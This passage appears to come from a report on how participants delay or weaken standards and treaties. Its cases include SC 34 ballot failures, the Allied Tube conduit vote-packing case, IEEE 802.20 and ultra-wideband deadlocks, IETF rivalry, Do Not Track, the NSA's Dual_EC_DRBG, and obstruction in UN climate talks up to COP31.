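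These failures caused delays. SC 34 reissued the RELAX NG correction ten days after the first ballot closed, and the new ballot, *Vote on DCOR to IS 19757-2:2003* (2007), ran until 14 January 2008, more than three months after the original closing date. Martin Bryan, who led the working group, complained in *Report on WG1 activity for December 2007 Meeting* (2007) that it had been forced to repeat ballots on standards that should already have been complete. He expected ISO to list the group's standards as late as a result. Bryan blamed countries whose only interest was Office Open XML. He estimated that about 66 per cent of the new members were ignoring their duty to vote, compared with 50 per cent of all current members, so the older members were not very reliable either.

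Rick Jelliffe, an XML specialist who took part in the standards work, gave that second point more weight. He found that 12 countries that had voted for Office Open XML and nine that had voted against it had not responded to a recent SC 34 ballot, and concluded that "both sides are equally slack". Updegrove, who had heard that about 90 per cent of earlier ballots had drawn enough responses, answered that Jelliffe should compare old members with new ones. Jelliffe replied in the comments to *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due* that SC 34 had grown from only ten members in 18 months. Many of the countries that joined before the final rush had never voted on a draft either. He thought the real problem was that countries had joined only because of OpenDocument or Office Open XML, and he wanted to reorganise SC 34 so that members would vote only on work that interested them.

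Both men worked from a faulty list. Updegrove mistook the eleven countries that upgraded in JTC 1 for SC 34's newcomers, and assumed that Ecuador, Jamaica and Uruguay had responded to a ballot in which they had no vote. Jelliffe counted eleven countries that did not respond among the earlier arrivals, but Holman's memos list four of them (Egypt, New Zealand, South Africa and Sri Lanka) among the late ones. The remaining seven are still enough to support Jelliffe's main point. In the RELAX NG ballot, ten of the eleven newcomers did not respond, but neither did 14 of the 27 older members. The newcomers responded much less often, but the subcommittee already had trouble getting responses before they joined.

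Probably nobody planned the paralysis. The newcomers had nothing to gain from keeping their P-member status in SC 34, and Holman told them it would make no difference to their rights at the Geneva meeting. The Office Open XML text used RELAX NG and NVDL, another language whose ballot failed for lack of responses, so Microsoft had no obvious reason to delay them. The countries most likely joined for one subject and ignored the rest.

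A spoiler could do the same on purpose. Every two silent members raise the number of responses needed by one, and staying silent requires no expert, arguments or recorded objection. The tactic stops working once the committee removes inactive members, as Bryan urged ISO to do.

### Steel against plastic

In a dispute over electrical wiring in the United States, the newcomers did join to block a proposal. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. The code approved steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. In 1980, a maker of plastic conduit asked the association to approve its product too, and one of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

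The US Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes how Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and its partners then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied alone recruited 155, including employees from divisions that did not sell electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 for memberships, registration and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition.

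The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, it would have won by 390 to 164 without them, and the absence of just five would have changed the result. The steel industry spent a little over $430 per recruit and delayed the change by at least one edition of the code. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987.

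The association's board rejected an appeal, finding that the steel companies had "circumvented" its rules but not violated them. The manufacturer, Indian Head, then sued under antitrust law. Allied admitted that it had conspired to keep plastic conduit out of the code and that it had a financial interest in doing so. This is much stronger evidence of intent than anyone produced about the new members of JTC 1. Yet the jury also found that Allied had acted at least partly on a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. That concern had a scientific basis, since burning plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in high-rise buildings. An objection can be both honest and commercially motivated, and in this case the blocking kept a safety code stricter.

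The jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in lost profits, which the law tripled to $11.4 million. Allied argued that it was immune because American antitrust law protects attempts to influence government, and governments routinely adopted the code. Seven of the nine justices rejected this defence. They held that a company with an economic interest loses that immunity when it helps decide a private standard in a body made up of market participants, at least for harm the standard causes by itself. Allied could lobby legislators or present accurate scientific evidence to the association, but it risked antitrust liability if it filled the meeting with voters who shared its financial interest. The majority noted that recruiting supporters for an election is lawful, but said the law need not protect the same tactic in private standard-setting. Robertson's comparison with voter registration would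 face the same objection.

Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, dissented, arguing that the campaign was a genuine effort to influence the law and deserved the same protection as other lobbying. The majority itself called the case "close to the line". It decided only the question of immunity and set no rules for judging other cases of packing. Still, liability made the tactic far more expensive, as a campaign that cost about $100,000 ended in damages more than a hundred times as large.

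### One vote per company at the IEEE

The IEEE, the engineers' professional association, stepped in while its 802.20 working group was still developing a mobile broadband standard for use in fast-moving vehicles. Participants voted as individuals, but many critics thought that some were really voting on behalf of Qualcomm, a maker of wireless technology. In January 2006, an Intel engineer complained that at least 20 consultants were improperly voting as a bloc in Qualcomm's favour, IT World Canada reported. The group's chair, Jerry Upton, had presented himself as an independent consultant but later disclosed that he worked for Qualcomm.

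Qualcomm accused its critics Intel and Motorola of stalling 802.20 to protect Mobile WiMAX, a competing technology they supported, according to Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard*. Motorola replied that it only wanted the group to follow IEEE procedures. Both accusations could have been true, since one side can pack a committee to push a standard through while the other uses complaints to slow it down.

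*Update on IEEE 802.20* (Mills, 2006) reproduces a May 2006 memo in which the IEEE's standards association said that it feared disclosures of participants' affiliations were "materially incomplete" and that the 802.20 group "has become dominated". In June the association's standards board, which Steve Mills chaired, suspended the group until 1 October. *Status of 802.20* (Mills, 2006) gave two main reasons. The group had faced repeated appeals, three of them still pending, and a preliminary investigation had found a lack of transparency and possible dominance. Neither memo named a company.

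In September, the board announced that it would replace all the group's officers and dissolve its ballot groups. Government Technology's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20 Broadband Wireless Standard Forward* adds that participants would have to disclose at each meeting who had directly or indirectly asked or paid them to attend. Consultants would have to name their consulting firm's client as well as the firm.

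The board also told the executive committee that oversees the 802 standards to prevent further dominance. The committee's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* (2006) covered both tactics that participants had alleged: forcing a standard through and deliberately blocking one. Neutral supervisors were hard to find. Seven of the 18 members listed in the statement took no part in decisions on 802.20, either because they had a conflict of interest or because they chose to step aside.

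New officers and fuller disclosure did not end the concerns, so in July 2007 the remaining supervisors gave each company or other entity a single vote, no matter how many participants were affiliated with it. The working group then approved its new draft unanimously, and the IEEE said that the draft had broader support than the original. The standards board had approved the finished standard by June 2008, two years after the suspension. The remedy saved the project, but any company that wanted to delay 802.20 would have benefited from the time it took.

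The supervisors then had to decide whether to restore individual voting. Matthew Sherman, a member who could not vote on the matter, suggested that they first determine whether anyone still dominated the group. In the same email discussion, Bob Grow doubted that they could (*need UC-EC second for Motion to return 802.20 to individual voting rights*, 2008). The original investigation had relied on patterns in individual votes, and the IEEE no longer had such detailed data because each company now voted through one person.

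## How do members delay or weaken technical standards from within a working group?

A working group member can often delay or weaken a standard without recruiting anyone. It can withhold the votes a proposal needs, keep disputing the meaning of a key term, or take over the drafting.

### Two camps and a 75 per cent threshold

Ultra-wideband radio sends data quickly, at very low power, across a broad range of frequencies. It reaches only about 80 feet, but electronics companies hoped it would replace the cables between computers, cameras and televisions. *Ultra Wideband Technology and the Struggle to Adopt a Standard* (Malakooty, 2006) describes how an IEEE task group, 802.15.3a, tried to standardise it. The group began reviewing proposals in January 2003, and by July only two were left. Intel and its allies, who later formed part of the WiMedia Alliance, wanted devices to hop between frequency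 bands. Motorola and its allies, who later founded the UWB Forum, wanted to disguise each signal as background noise.

A proposal needed half of the votes to win a round, then 75 per cent in a confirmation vote. If it failed two confirmation votes, the contest between the two finalists began again, and eliminated proposals stayed out. The Intel camp usually got about 60 per cent. In July 2004, the Motorola camp won a round by 74 votes to 73. Confirmation would have taken 111 of those 147 votes, so any 37 voters could block it, and each camp had about twice that many.

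Pulse~LINK, a member of both alliances, proposed a common signalling mode that would let the two kinds of device work together. The UWB Forum supported the idea, but the Intel camp refused to change its proposal. The vote split evenly, and the group dropped the compromise.

On 19 January 2006, the task group voted to disband, with 94.7 per cent in favour. Microwave Journal wrote that this was probably the group's only consensus in at least two years. Heile (2006), who chaired the parent working group, told IEEE staff in an email that the process had been in "total deadlock". He wrote that one camp had been willing to work on a joint proposal, while the other was not and had enough votes to block progress. He did not say which camp was which. The fate of the common signalling mode suggests that the Intel camp was the one blocking progress, although Heile may have had another joint proposal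 in mind.

Heile's email and the votes document the blocking, but they don't show that anyone wanted the technology to have no standard. Each camp wanted its own design to win, but would rather have no standard than the other's. Malakooty notes that the prospect of paying royalties can give a company a strong preference of this kind. Both sides admitted that some members voted for their employer's proposal rather than the best one. WiMedia also accused the UWB Forum of hiring consultants to add votes, much as critics accused Qualcomm's supporters in 802.20, but this remained an allegation. In November 2004, the IEEE informally suggested giving each company one vote, but members showed little interest.

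Neither camp lost much by holding out, because both could do without the IEEE. eWeek reported that they would now compete in the market, and that WiMedia had turned to Ecma, another standards association, the previous August. At the same meeting in Hawaii, the IEEE group developing a faster version of Wi-Fi unanimously accepted a compromise draft, according to Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006). The IEEE's general way of working therefore can't alone explain the deadlock.

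### How much delay does ordinary rivalry cause?

Simcoe (2010) measured how commercial rivalry affected the speed of the IETF, the internet standards body, in *Standard Setting Committees*, published in final form in the American Economic Review in 2012. The IETF suited the study because its membership changed quickly, with the private sector's share of participants rising from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent by 2001. Simcoe timed 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received from 1993 to 2003 and revised at least once.

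Commercially important standards might take longer just because they are more complicated, so Simcoe needed a comparison group. The IETF also publishes informational and experimental documents, which go through the same process, often in the same working groups, but do not become standards. A slow chair or a difficult technology should delay both, but companies have much less reason to fight over the documents that nobody is expected to follow.

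Simcoe estimated how much commercial conflict a working group faced using its "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on the group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net, or a foreign equivalent, in the year before the draft was submitted. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the comparison documents. The commercial share rose by 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of 234 days, or almost eight months. The average standard took 774 days and the average comparison document 595.

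The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, which removes lasting differences between groups, and rose to 12.3 days when he allowed for the possibility that controversial drafts had switched to the non-standards track. The delays were longest in areas such as internet applications, where companies were introducing new products, and small or absent in some of the older, more basic layers of the network.

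Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about another five months. Simcoe suggests this is because these authors have less to trade. A large vendor can give way on one standard in return for help with another, but a university researcher usually works on only one or two.

These results are evidence of rivalry but not of sabotage, because the ratio measures who was on a mailing list and not what they wanted. Simcoe's model, like Farrell and Simcoe's war of attrition, assumes that every participant would benefit from a standard. Some of the delay may be useful, because the technology improves while the committee deliberates.

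If a spoiler succeeded completely, the draft would be abandoned rather than published late. Simcoe's main estimate excludes the 933 of the 2,601 drafts that expired without publication. A further calculation that included them still linked commercial participation to slower standards, but it could not show why any particular draft expired. A late standard is not enough evidence that a company was spoiling, since ordinary competition could account for a delay of eight months.

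### Do Not Track and the meaning of "tracking"

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, set up a Tracking Protection Working Group in 2011. Its members wanted people to be able to set their browsers to send websites a "Do Not Track" signal. One of the group's documents specified the signal. Another covered what a website had to do if it claimed to respect the signal, which required the group to agree on what tracking was.

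A company could accept a strict-sounding ban on tracking because the definition of tracking left its own business alone. Suppose a newspaper records which of its own articles a reader opens, and an advertising network recognises the same reader on fifty different sites. A narrow definition might cover only the network. An even narrower one might let the network keep collecting data as long as it stopped using them to choose advertisements. A company could also reject every definition, as Halden's engineer did, so that the ban never took effect.

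In July 2013, the working group had to choose between building on a June draft and building on a text from the Digital Advertising Alliance (a coalition of advertising trade groups) and some other members. The group chose the June draft, according to W3C's *Explanatory memorandum*.

The alliance left that autumn. In a letter that AdExchanger printed in full, it said that after more than two years of "good-faith effort" it no longer believed the group could produce a workable solution. It planned to convene its own forum instead. It complained that the group had not agreed on what harm it was trying to prevent, what "tracking" meant, how to limit the use of unique identifiers, or what effect a user's choice should have (TechFreedom, *The Digital Advertising Alliance explains why it's quitting*).

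TechFreedom, a policy group, took the missing definition as proof that the process had failed. The Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, called the withdrawal a "sad episode" that showed why Europe and the United States needed strong data protection laws. It said it would keep working with the W3C.

Neither account settles who was to blame. The group had failed to define its central term, but the alliance was a party to the disagreement over it, so the failure doesn't show that only the other members were at fault. The industry was also divided. Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group* reported that some associations on the alliance's board intended to stay in the group.

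The claim that the alliance was spoiling is inferred from its interests. Advertisers could keep tracking people while the definition remained open, whereas privacy groups gained nothing until it was settled. The alliance submitted a full proposal, which suggests that it wanted some kind of standard, although a company that hoped to dilute the text would have done the same. In 2014 it asked the W3C to drop the work altogether, according to Associations Now (2014), which is clear evidence of what it wanted by then. But it had already lost the argument over the base text and left the group, so the request is weak evidence of why it joined.

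The alliance's departure gives a rough test of whether it had been the main obstacle. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported that the W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, promised to continue "with renewed momentum". Peter Swire, who had resigned as co-chair earlier that month, was doubtful. The group worked for over five more years without producing a standard for compliance. The W3C closed it on 17 January 2019 and five days later published *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) as a Note, which does not have the status of a standard.

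Removing the objector was not enough, because Do Not Track was voluntary and needed the cooperation of the companies that received the signal, whether or not they had a seat in the group. An industry can defeat a voluntary standard like this by ignoring it, and so has less need to obstruct the drafting.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and control of the text

Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess, and software creates those keys with a random number generator. Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, was a generator from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect American communications but also intercepts and decodes other people's. If the NSA wanted to exploit a weak generator, it needed a finished standard that many people used, so it had no reason to delay the standard as an opponent might.

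Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how the weakness works. The standard includes two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step, the generator multiplies its secret state, s, by Q to produce an output and by P to produce its next state. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person can take an output, sQ, and multiply it by d:

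d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

The result is the generator's next secret state, which lets an attacker predict all the numbers that follow unless the user mixes in fresh data. The generator hides 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. For anyone who doesn't know d, the calculation is too hard to be practical.

Dual EC began in a committee called X9, which writes American national standards for banking. Drafts went from there to ISO and to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ISO published its version in 2005, NIST published its own in June 2006, and the American national standard came out in 2007.

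At ISO, the entire draft was replaced. By 2003, a subcommittee of JTC 1 had written its own draft without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page alternative, which was based on the unfinished X9 text and included Dual EC. The standard ISO published also included Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues call this a "rather blunt takeover".

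An internal NSA memo quoted by Maclean's mentions "behind-the-scenes finessing" with the head of the Canadian delegation before the agency submitted its rewrite. The memo adds, "Eventually, N.S.A. became the sole editor." FCW's *NIST reopens NSA-altered standards* (2013) applied that phrase to the NIST standard, but the reference to a national delegation fits ISO better.

The NSA's role in the American texts was less visible. NIST supplied the editor for the relevant part of the X9 standard, and NIST's own version named two authors, both NIST employees. One of them, John Kelsey, later wrote in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that the NSA had co-authored the document but appeared only in its acknowledgements. Readers therefore could not easily learn that an intelligence agency had supplied the algorithm and its two points.

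### Why the warnings failed

Experts identified Dual EC's two main flaws early. Its output was slightly biased, and its elliptic curve points could conceal a back door.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | Kelsey asks a fellow drafter, Don Johnson, where Q came from | Johnson replies that the NSA rejected an openly generated Q and barred him from discussing the idea publicly |
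| 2005 | Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reports the possible back door to X9 | The drafters let users generate their own points but keep the NSA's as the default |
| March 2006 | Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, shows that the output is biased | NIST keeps Dual EC |
| May 2006 | Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improve the attack and call Dual EC insecure | NIST publishes the standard in June with the bias intact |
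| August 2007 | Ferguson and Dan Shumow describe the possible back door at a public conference | NIST declines to withdraw Dual EC |

*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, gives the fullest official explanation and includes separate assessments by outside experts. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, found that NIST deferred to the NSA because nobody on its own staff specialised in the relevant mathematics. In his notes on an early draft, Kelsey asked for help from "one of the NSA guys" and admitted, "I'm really blowing smoke here."

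NIST had some reason to trust the NSA, which in the 1970s had improved the internal design of the Data Encryption Standard, the government's first public encryption standard. But the NSA had also argued for cutting the keys from 64 bits to 56. Each lost bit halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker had 256 times fewer to try. Felten knew of no technical reason for the cut. A member can weaken one part of a standard while improving another, and the improvements make the harmful changes harder to question.

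The response to the 2005 warning changed little, though it looked like a concession. The NSA said it had generated the points in "a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices to qualify for government certification. NIST's text let users generate their own points but advised against it, and its certification rules accepted only the original ones. Kelsey wrote in the December 2013 slides *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had ever used points they generated themselves.

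NIST also put the burden of proof on the critics. According to the Visiting Committee's minutes, NIST had asked whether it thought there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. After the 2007 presentation, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers. Outsiders could hardly provide any, because only the people who had generated the points knew how they had done it.

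Felten adds that standards committees often accept an item with one determined backer if it "seems harmless". Dual EC was one of four generators in the NIST standard and by far the slowest, so few people seemed likely to choose it. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that he had told the drafters that the agency would use Dual EC but nobody else would. However, the security company RSA made it the default in one of its software libraries, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so.

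Outsiders also had trouble reaching the drafters in time. X9's drafts were generally not public, so most academics could comment only after NIST published its own draft, and they then had six and a half weeks. Gjøsteen missed the deadline. Yet NIST acted on other people's comments that arrived after it, which suggests that lateness was not the real obstacle. Kelsey's list of causes includes an editing committee that "ignored or minimized feedback from outside".

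Kostyuk and Landau give public vetting much of the credit for how seldom approved cryptographic standards fail. In this case, vetting found the flaws but did not get them fixed, because the critics could only publish objections and the people who could edit the text did not act.

### How far is the NSA's intent documented?

News reports on 5 September 2013, based on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, led NIST to advise everyone within days to stop using Dual EC. In April 2014 it issued a draft without the algorithm. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* dates the final revision to June 2015, almost eight years after the public presentation of the back door. NIST also promised to name the NSA as a co-author where it was one and to answer every public comment in public. Kelsey thought most of the procedural changes would not be enough without more independent expertise and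 a different culture at NIST.

The leaked documents describe a programme to influence standards so that the NSA could exploit the systems that used them. This is direct evidence of a general aim, and there is no such evidence in the ultra-wideband dispute or Do Not Track. It is still an inference that the NSA had a back door in Dual EC, because nobody has published the number d or shown that the agency kept it. Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door. Steven Lipner, a Microsoft executive who also contributed an assessment, wrote more cautiously that, to his knowledge, nobody had confirmed the Snowden allegations.

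Two drafting decisions add to the suspicion. Discarding more bits of each output would have fixed the bias and made the back door impractical to use, but the NSA argued that the fix was unnecessary. Users of the 2006 version who mixed extra data into the generator often disabled the back door without knowing it, and in March 2007 NIST added a step that made it work again in those cases. The step's official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have done that.

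NIST said in 2013 that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard", and Felten concluded that its staff had believed in good faith that the standard had no back door. If he is right, most of the people who wrote and defended the weak standard intended it to be secure.

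## How did reluctant members affect climate negotiations and voluntary environmental programmes?

In the UN climate talks, one reluctant country can block a decision without allies or control of the draft, because decisions normally pass only if nobody objects. The talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty. Its parties, which include almost every country, meet each year at a Conference of the Parties (COP), and two subsidiary bodies do much of the preparatory work.

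### The voting rule that countries never adopted

UN climate talks run on consensus, though nobody designed them to. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traces the practice to a dispute that began before the first COP, which was held in Berlin in 1995. The convention required that conference to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. Rule 42 of the secretariat's draft let a two-thirds majority decide a question once every effort to reach consensus had failed. Other UN treaties had similar fallbacks.

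Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, argued that substantive decisions should require consensus, with no fallback to a vote. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait led them, advised by US-based lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies. During meetings, the lobbyists passed notes to the two delegations or whispered in their ears, until the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the floor. The Berlin conference was about to decide whether to negotiate a stronger treaty, and two lawyers wrote at the time that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted new protocols to require consensus so that they could keep blocking any strong treaty.

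Donor countries, especially the United States and France, were also an obstacle. They insisted on consensus for financial decisions because developing countries could otherwise outvote them. OPEC then proposed deciding everything, including finance, by a three-quarters majority. Developing countries liked the idea, but the donors could not accept it. The conference ended without a voting rule, and the parties have since applied the draft rules "with the exception of draft rule 42", according to UNFCCC documents.

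The gap is hard to close because adopting rule 42 requires the consensus that the rule is meant to replace. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed adding a voting rule to the convention itself, which a three-quarters majority can amend. But each government would have had to ratify the amendment, so it might have bound only some parties, and the proposal never won enough support. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) records that COP31 put it off again on 9 November 2026. Oil exporters created the deadlock, but they can't be the only reason it has lasted, since Depledge finds that most parties are extremely reluctant to vote even on procedural questions where the rules allow it.

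The talks still produced the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. The main harm from requiring consensus was that the parties weakened, postponed or abandoned many decisions because of a few objections. This is an example of Underdal's law of the least ambitious program, although nobody can know what a majority would have passed.

### How Saudi Arabia slowed the talks

Depledge (2008), in *Striving for No*, argued that Saudi Arabia took part in climate negotiations in order to obstruct them, whereas scholars of international relations often assume that negotiators want an agreement, however hard they bargain. De Pryck, Viola and colleagues (2025), in *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, review the research on how Saudi Arabia and other countries have obstructed negotiations.

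The simplest way to delay climate negotiations is to keep talking. By custom, a chair can't refuse to let a party speak, so the Saudi delegation has repeatedly raised points of order, objected, and restated its position under one agenda item after another. Each intervention is legitimate, but together they use up the session.

Saudi Arabia also linked its demands to other countries' priorities. Many developing countries wanted help adapting to a warmer climate, but Saudi Arabia made progress on adaptation conditional on talks about "response measures", meaning the economic harm that emission cuts might do to countries such as oil exporters. This slowed work on adaptation, and the countries that lost most were often Saudi Arabia's own partners in the Group of 77 (G77), the main coalition of developing countries.

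Holding office gave the oil exporters early information and some control over the process. Delegates from OPEC countries chaired the G77 for six of the eleven years from 1994 to 2004, and Saudi Arabia has been continuously represented on the committee that advises the COP president.

OPEC countries joined the Kyoto Protocol only when it was certain to enter into force, so that they could influence how it worked. This comes very close to spoiler participation as defined here, though a country may also join a treaty late to protect itself without wanting the treaty to fail. The United States never ratified the protocol but kept attending the meetings, where it sometimes blocked issues.

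Reluctant members also dispute wording. Saudi Arabia has long argued that the convention is "not an energy treaty". In the Paris negotiations, it and other oil exporters opposed any long-term goal that contained the word "carbon", including "decarbonisation" and "carbon neutrality". When governments approved the latest reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, Saudi Arabia tried at least seven times to add the word "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions. A call to cut unabated emissions allows countries to keep burning oil if equipment captures the carbon dioxide. Adding one adjective can therefore narrow a commitment about as much as changing "shall" to "should" in a technical standard.

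These records are good evidence of what the Saudi delegation did. The argument about its aims relies on the delegation having acted in similar ways for three decades, on many different subjects. In *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023), the Climate Social Science Network, an academic group, found little sign that the strategy had changed.

### When chairs overruled objectors

ISO and IEC state in writing that sustained opposition is not a veto, but the climate talks have no working definition of consensus. Chairs usually take it to mean that nobody has stated an objection, though cases in Depledge's account show that they have applied this test in very different ways.

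| Conference | Objection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1995 | A few countries, mainly in OPEC, opposed the mandate to negotiate what became the Kyoto Protocol | The conference adopted it, and the objectors lodged reservations |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six countries opposed the Copenhagen Accord | The conference did not adopt it |
| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia opposed the Cancún Agreements | The president overruled Bolivia |
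| Doha, 2012 | Russia, supported by Belarus and Ukraine, asked to speak before a vote-free decision on extending the Kyoto Protocol | The president ignored the request and declared the text adopted |
| Paris, 2015 | Nicaragua asked to speak before the Paris Agreement passed | The president declared the agreement adopted without acknowledging the request |

At Cancún, Bolivia objected to the agreements because it thought they were too weak. The COP president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, told Bolivia that "consensus does not mean unanimity" and that one delegation had no right of veto. A chair who can overrule a lone objector can do so just as easily when that country wants a stronger agreement as when it wants a weaker one.

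Espinosa at least answered the objection. At Doha, the president, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah of Qatar, gavelled through the extension of the Kyoto Protocol while Russia was asking to speak. The extension stood, but the way it was adopted caused problems for the parties six months later.

### Bonn, June 2013

A subsidiary body can't begin its formal work until it has adopted an agenda, which also takes consensus. If parties dispute a proposed item, the chair normally consults them and, if they still disagree, suggests dropping the item or moving it to the next session, according to guidance for chairs from the UNFCCC (2017).

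When the Subsidiary Body for Implementation met in Bonn on 3 June 2013, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine proposed a new agenda item on how the parties make decisions, because of a grievance over the Doha conference. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–14 June 2013* (2013), most other parties agreed that the subject was important but did not want a separate item on it. They offered to start work while consultations continued, but the three countries refused. By 11 June, the body had lost eight days. The chair, Tomasz Chruszczow of Poland, then offered to set up a group on decision-making under an existing item, to begin immediately after the agenda was settled, but the three countries refused this too.

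The G77 asked Chruszczow to "gavel the way forward" regardless, as the president had done at Doha. Russia said this would be a "blatant breach" of the rules, and Chruszczow declined. The body did no substantive work in the two-week session. Its budget and its negotiations on "loss and damage", the harm from climate change that countries can't adapt to, had to wait until November. But the other subsidiary body, which deals with science and technology, used some of the spare meeting time and made good progress on forests and agriculture.

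Three countries stopped the session, but their motive is less clear. Third World Network reported that the Russian delegate argued that officials who ignored procedure were destroying the talks' credibility, and officials had in fact done this at Doha. Tuvalu's delegate compared the tactic to "deliberately crashing a car to show that the seatbelts don't work". By 11 June, Russia could have had the discussion it said it wanted, but it refused. This suggests that it also wanted formal recognition of its complaint, or wanted the other countries to face consequences for overruling it. Either motive would make the episode a reprisal over procedure rather than an attempt to weaken climate policy, though the delay was the same in any case.

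Russia got its agenda item at the next COP, in Warsaw, but the yearly consultations on it became a formality. In November 2026, countries again failed to agree on the item and carried it over to the next session.

### One verb at Katowice

In October 2018, the IPCC published a special report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, at COP24 in Katowice, Poland, the subsidiary body for science had to decide whether its conclusions would "welcome" the report, which would imply approval, or "note" it, which would only acknowledge that it existed.

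On 8 December, small island states, the least developed countries, the European Union and many others asked the body to welcome the IPCC's report. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed this. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018), the United States said that the IPCC's acceptance of the report did not mean that the US endorsed it. After conferring informally, the parties considered welcoming "the effort of the IPCC experts" instead of the report. Many rejected this too, and the body invoked draft rule 16, which automatically moves unfinished business to the next session.

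Eco-Business' *COP24* adds that climate-vulnerable countries triggered the postponement because they were furious at the idea of only noting the report. The four reluctant countries had blocked the stronger verb, but their opponents preferred no conclusion to a weak one. A simple count of delayed decisions would wrongly attribute this delay to the climate-vulnerable countries.

The choice of verb had little direct effect because it changed neither the report nor any country's emission target. De Pryck and colleagues attribute the resistance to fear that welcoming the report would imply support for the 1.5°C goal and for more ambitious action. A country has reason to contest even a single word if it expects the next text to be based on the current one.

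### Belém and Antalya

At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, countries that opposed a "phase-out" of fossil fuels accepted a call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than half of the countries present wanted the final agreement to refer explicitly to a phase-out. ADHRB's *Saudi Arabia actively undermines Cop30 deal* (2025) says that Saudi Arabia led the resistance, and that its delegate warned that consensus would collapse over any language targeting the Saudi oil industry. ADHRB is a human rights group that campaigns against Gulf governments, so its account is partisan, but the final decision did leave out a proposed roadmap for the transition.

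Delays continued in June 2026, when negotiators at the preparatory session in Bonn used rule 16 to postpone a text on the global goal for adaptation, as Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* explains. COP31 adopted a decision on that goal five months later.

At COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, countries seeking stronger action, rather than reluctant members, opposed the final deal. The Turkish and Australian presidency proposed an overall political agreement, the "Antalya pact", without a clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) lists Norway, Panama, Belize, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands among the objectors.

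Accounts differ on who was to blame. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU because it threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition, while many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. They write for Third World Network, which is sympathetic to developing countries' positions. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, said the EU and others had insisted on the fossil fuel wording while Saudi Arabia insisted that "these words must be out". Goodfellow (2026), who relays Bowen's remarks in *The COP We Need #7*, also notes that OPEC's secretary general defended the final text and said oil producers had been willing to accept it.

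Both accounts can be accurate. Saudi Arabia made its demand while the presidency was still writing the text, so it did not need to object at the end. The countries that wanted stronger wording could only accept the result or refuse it in public. Anyone who looked only at the final plenary would conclude that the EU and the Marshall Islands were the ones obstructing agreement.

A two-thirds voting rule might not have saved the transition roadmap. The EU reportedly claimed that 130 countries supported it, two fewer than needed if all 198 parties voted. Chatterjee and Kung dispute even that figure, because several large groups of developing countries opposed the idea. The rule might instead have allowed the weaker pact to pass over the EU's objection. After the talks collapsed, some participants called for an end to consensus on political decisions, but the reforms that the UN's climate chief,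 Simon Stiell, announced on 3 December did not include this change, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026).

### Economic interests and rich countries' obstruction

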